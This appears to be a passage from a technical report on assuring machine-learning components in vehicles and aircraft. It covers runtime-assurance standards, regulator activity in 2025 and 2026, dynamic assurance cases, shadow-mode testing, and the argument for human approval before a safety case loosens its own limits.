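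This formula does not check whether the monitor and the Recovery Function are fast enough together. For example, the monitor and the brake may both cover the same condition, but the car would not be safe there if the monitor needs half a second to detect a fault and the brake must start within 0.3 seconds. To address this, a separate requirement makes the designer quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

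The applicant still decides what counts as the whole system, where the boundaries lie, how large the safety margins are and how the monitors work. Nagarajan and colleagues say the group left out some implementation guidance because it would have been too prescriptive. An assessor therefore has to examine the applicant's numbers even when the system complies with F3269-21.

### Regulators and standards in late 2026

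The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about the learned component itself as well as the parts that guard it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes data quality, robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control in AI assurance. It suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance, data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. This goes further than F3269-21, which offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance of the Complex Function.

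EASA published a proposal for detailed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, but the rules are not final. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March, that EASA's responses were still pending in September and that a second proposal for specific fields of aviation will follow. EASA (2026) also invited comments until August on a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present.

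In the meantime, EASA applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an EASA manager said that an AI-based traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) finds that EASA gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into assurance evidence for its learned component.

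The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in operation. FAA staff also worked on the industry standard F3269-21. Mike Vukas of the FAA contributed an example in which an autopilot learns in flight, a Recovery Function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup. FAA staff involvement shows interest in the approach, but it is not FAA approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components.

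The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a standard on machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish best practices for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. It also lists a separate document on reinforcement learning, planned for mid-2027.

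According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe road-vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. The standard also states that field monitoring from outside the vehicle can affect safety indirectly, so a manufacturer that relies on a server to detect worn cameras should include the server in its safety case. However, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

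The EU's AI Act affects most vehicles and aircraft only through the laws for their sectors. Section B of its Annex I lists motor vehicles, motorcycles, farm vehicles, trains, marine equipment and uncrewed aircraft. For high-risk AI in these products, most of the Act's duties do not apply directly, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the sector laws. Article 108 adds this obligation to the EU's basic aviation law, and EASA drew up NPA 2025-07 in response.

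Where the high-risk duties do apply directly, an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The maker of the car in the example should watch EU vehicle-approval law more closely than either date.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

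A *dynamic assurance case* links the claims in a safety case to monitors, so a monitor reading can show that a claim no longer holds. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for keeping such a case up to date from design through operation and later changes. It cites earlier work which found that engineers maintain safety cases largely by hand, and that this is costly and error-prone.

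The framework uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which goals state claims, strategies divide them into smaller goals and solutions refer to evidence. Engineers add machine-readable tags to the goals. A tag can identify the monitor for a goal, set the lowest acceptable confidence in the goal or record the estimated effort of replacing its evidence.

1. If a monitor finds that an assumption is false, it reopens the goal and attaches a log. A goal also reopens if the calculated confidence in it falls below the threshold, for example 0.95.
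2. After an update, an incident or persistent alarms, engineers collect the changes, logs and reopened goals, and an impact analysis classifies each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Tools repeat inexpensive proofs and calculations automatically. People deal with the complex goals and those with serious consequences.
4. Once new evidence is available, the goal closes under a new version number, and its monitor gets its old threshold back or a new one.

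So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage. When an engineer changes the list of properties and saves it, their software runs PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities in a model of the system, and writes a new argument from the results. Engineers still have to insert the tags and link the results of a second model checker by hand. The case study is a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a higher one. The model contains no learned components, and the monitors for use in operation are future work.

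The case study also shows why a person has to check what the software produces. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its cautious mode, but its formula requires only that the robot is certain to be in that mode at some point when radiation is at the warning level. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would pass. The second model checker does test the response to each reading, so the design may well be right. But software that rewrites the argument automatically would repeat the mismatch between the claim and the formula every time.

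Reopening a goal does not by itself make anyone safer, so the car needs a restriction for as long as the review takes. Engineers should attach a restriction to each goal in advance, such as no driving in fog while the claim about detection range in fog is open.

### Model updates, sensor wear and shadow mode

F3269-21 aims to let manufacturers upgrade the Complex Function after certification with little change to the approval. This works if the evidence for the trusted parts does not depend on the Complex Function, as with the switch that stops a car in front of a wall. But the speed limits in the pedestrian example come from detection distances measured with one version of the detector. A new version may detect people earlier on average but later in fog, so the recorded distances are no longer valid after an update, though the emergency brake tests still are.

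Engineers can rebuild those records by running the new version on stored recordings of approaches to pedestrians. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1% in each of 50 situations, they need 299 independent successes per situation, or 14,950 in total. As with an uncertainty wrapper, they must not have used these recordings to train or choose the new version.

Sensors also wear out while the software stays the same. Suppose the detector's range shrinks by 2 m a year as the lens gets scratched. The 6.2 m margin on a dry road at 15 m/s would be gone in about three years, but the change on any single day would be too small for a monitor to detect. The safety case should therefore set an expiry date for evidence about sensors and require an inspection before then, which must include the monitors' own sensors.

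In *shadow mode*, a component runs in cars on the road without controlling anything, which is a good way to measure a monitor's false alarms. The earlier example needed about 3,000 hours of normal driving without an unnecessary emergency stop, and 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would accumulate those hours in three days. Someone has to check whether each alarm was justified, and data from three days in July can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate in November fog.

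Shadow mode is less suitable for measuring missed pedestrians. Suppose the cars pass 10,000 pedestrians. The current detector misses 200 and the new version misses 100, including 80 that the current one also misses. If engineers look only at cases where the two disagree, they find 120 people whom only the current detector missed and 20 whom only the new one missed. They can correctly conclude that the new version is better, but they would put its miss rate at 0.2% when it is 1%. By looking back from later detections, they would find some of the 80 people both versions missed, but not those whom neither version ever detected.

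Shadow mode also cannot show how the new version's decisions would affect the drive, because the new version does not control the car. If it falsely detects a pedestrian, the error appears in the log, but the car does not brake in response, so drivers behind it do not have to react. Engineers need a test track or a simulator to study those effects.

### Whether a case may revise itself

A safety case that revises itself could escape review. Suppose software may raise the speed limit in fog by 1% after every month without an incident. After two years, the limit has risen from 10.2 to 13.0 m/s. On a wet road the car then needs about 42 m to stop, including the buffer, but its detector still finds people only within 30 m. Each increase was small and seemed to be supported by data, but no one approved the total. The data were weak because a car seldom meets a pedestrian in fog.

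The usual reply is that the system should select only among variants that experts approved beforehand, as with conditional safety certificates. F3269-21 likewise allows varying boundaries, provided the designer determines them during design. The regulator can then review every variant before the car goes into service. If the car records each selection, investigators can find out which limits were in force when an accident happened.

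This answers the objection for selection, but the reviewers also have to approve the monitors that determine which variant applies. As with success records for each situation, every added condition multiplies the number of variants to review. Updates and new field data fall outside the approved set, so a person has to approve any change based on them. One reasonable exception would be to let the car switch to a stricter approved variant when new data look bad, and require a person's approval before it returns to the less strict one.

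Waiting for approval sacrifices some performance. If an update extends the detector's range in fog from 30 m to 40 m, the stopping formula would allow 12.5 m/s on a wet road, but the car has to stay at 10.2 m/s until someone reviews the change. The reviewer should approve only 12.2 m/s, because that is the emergency brake's limit on a wet road, which software that checked only the detector's margin would have missed.
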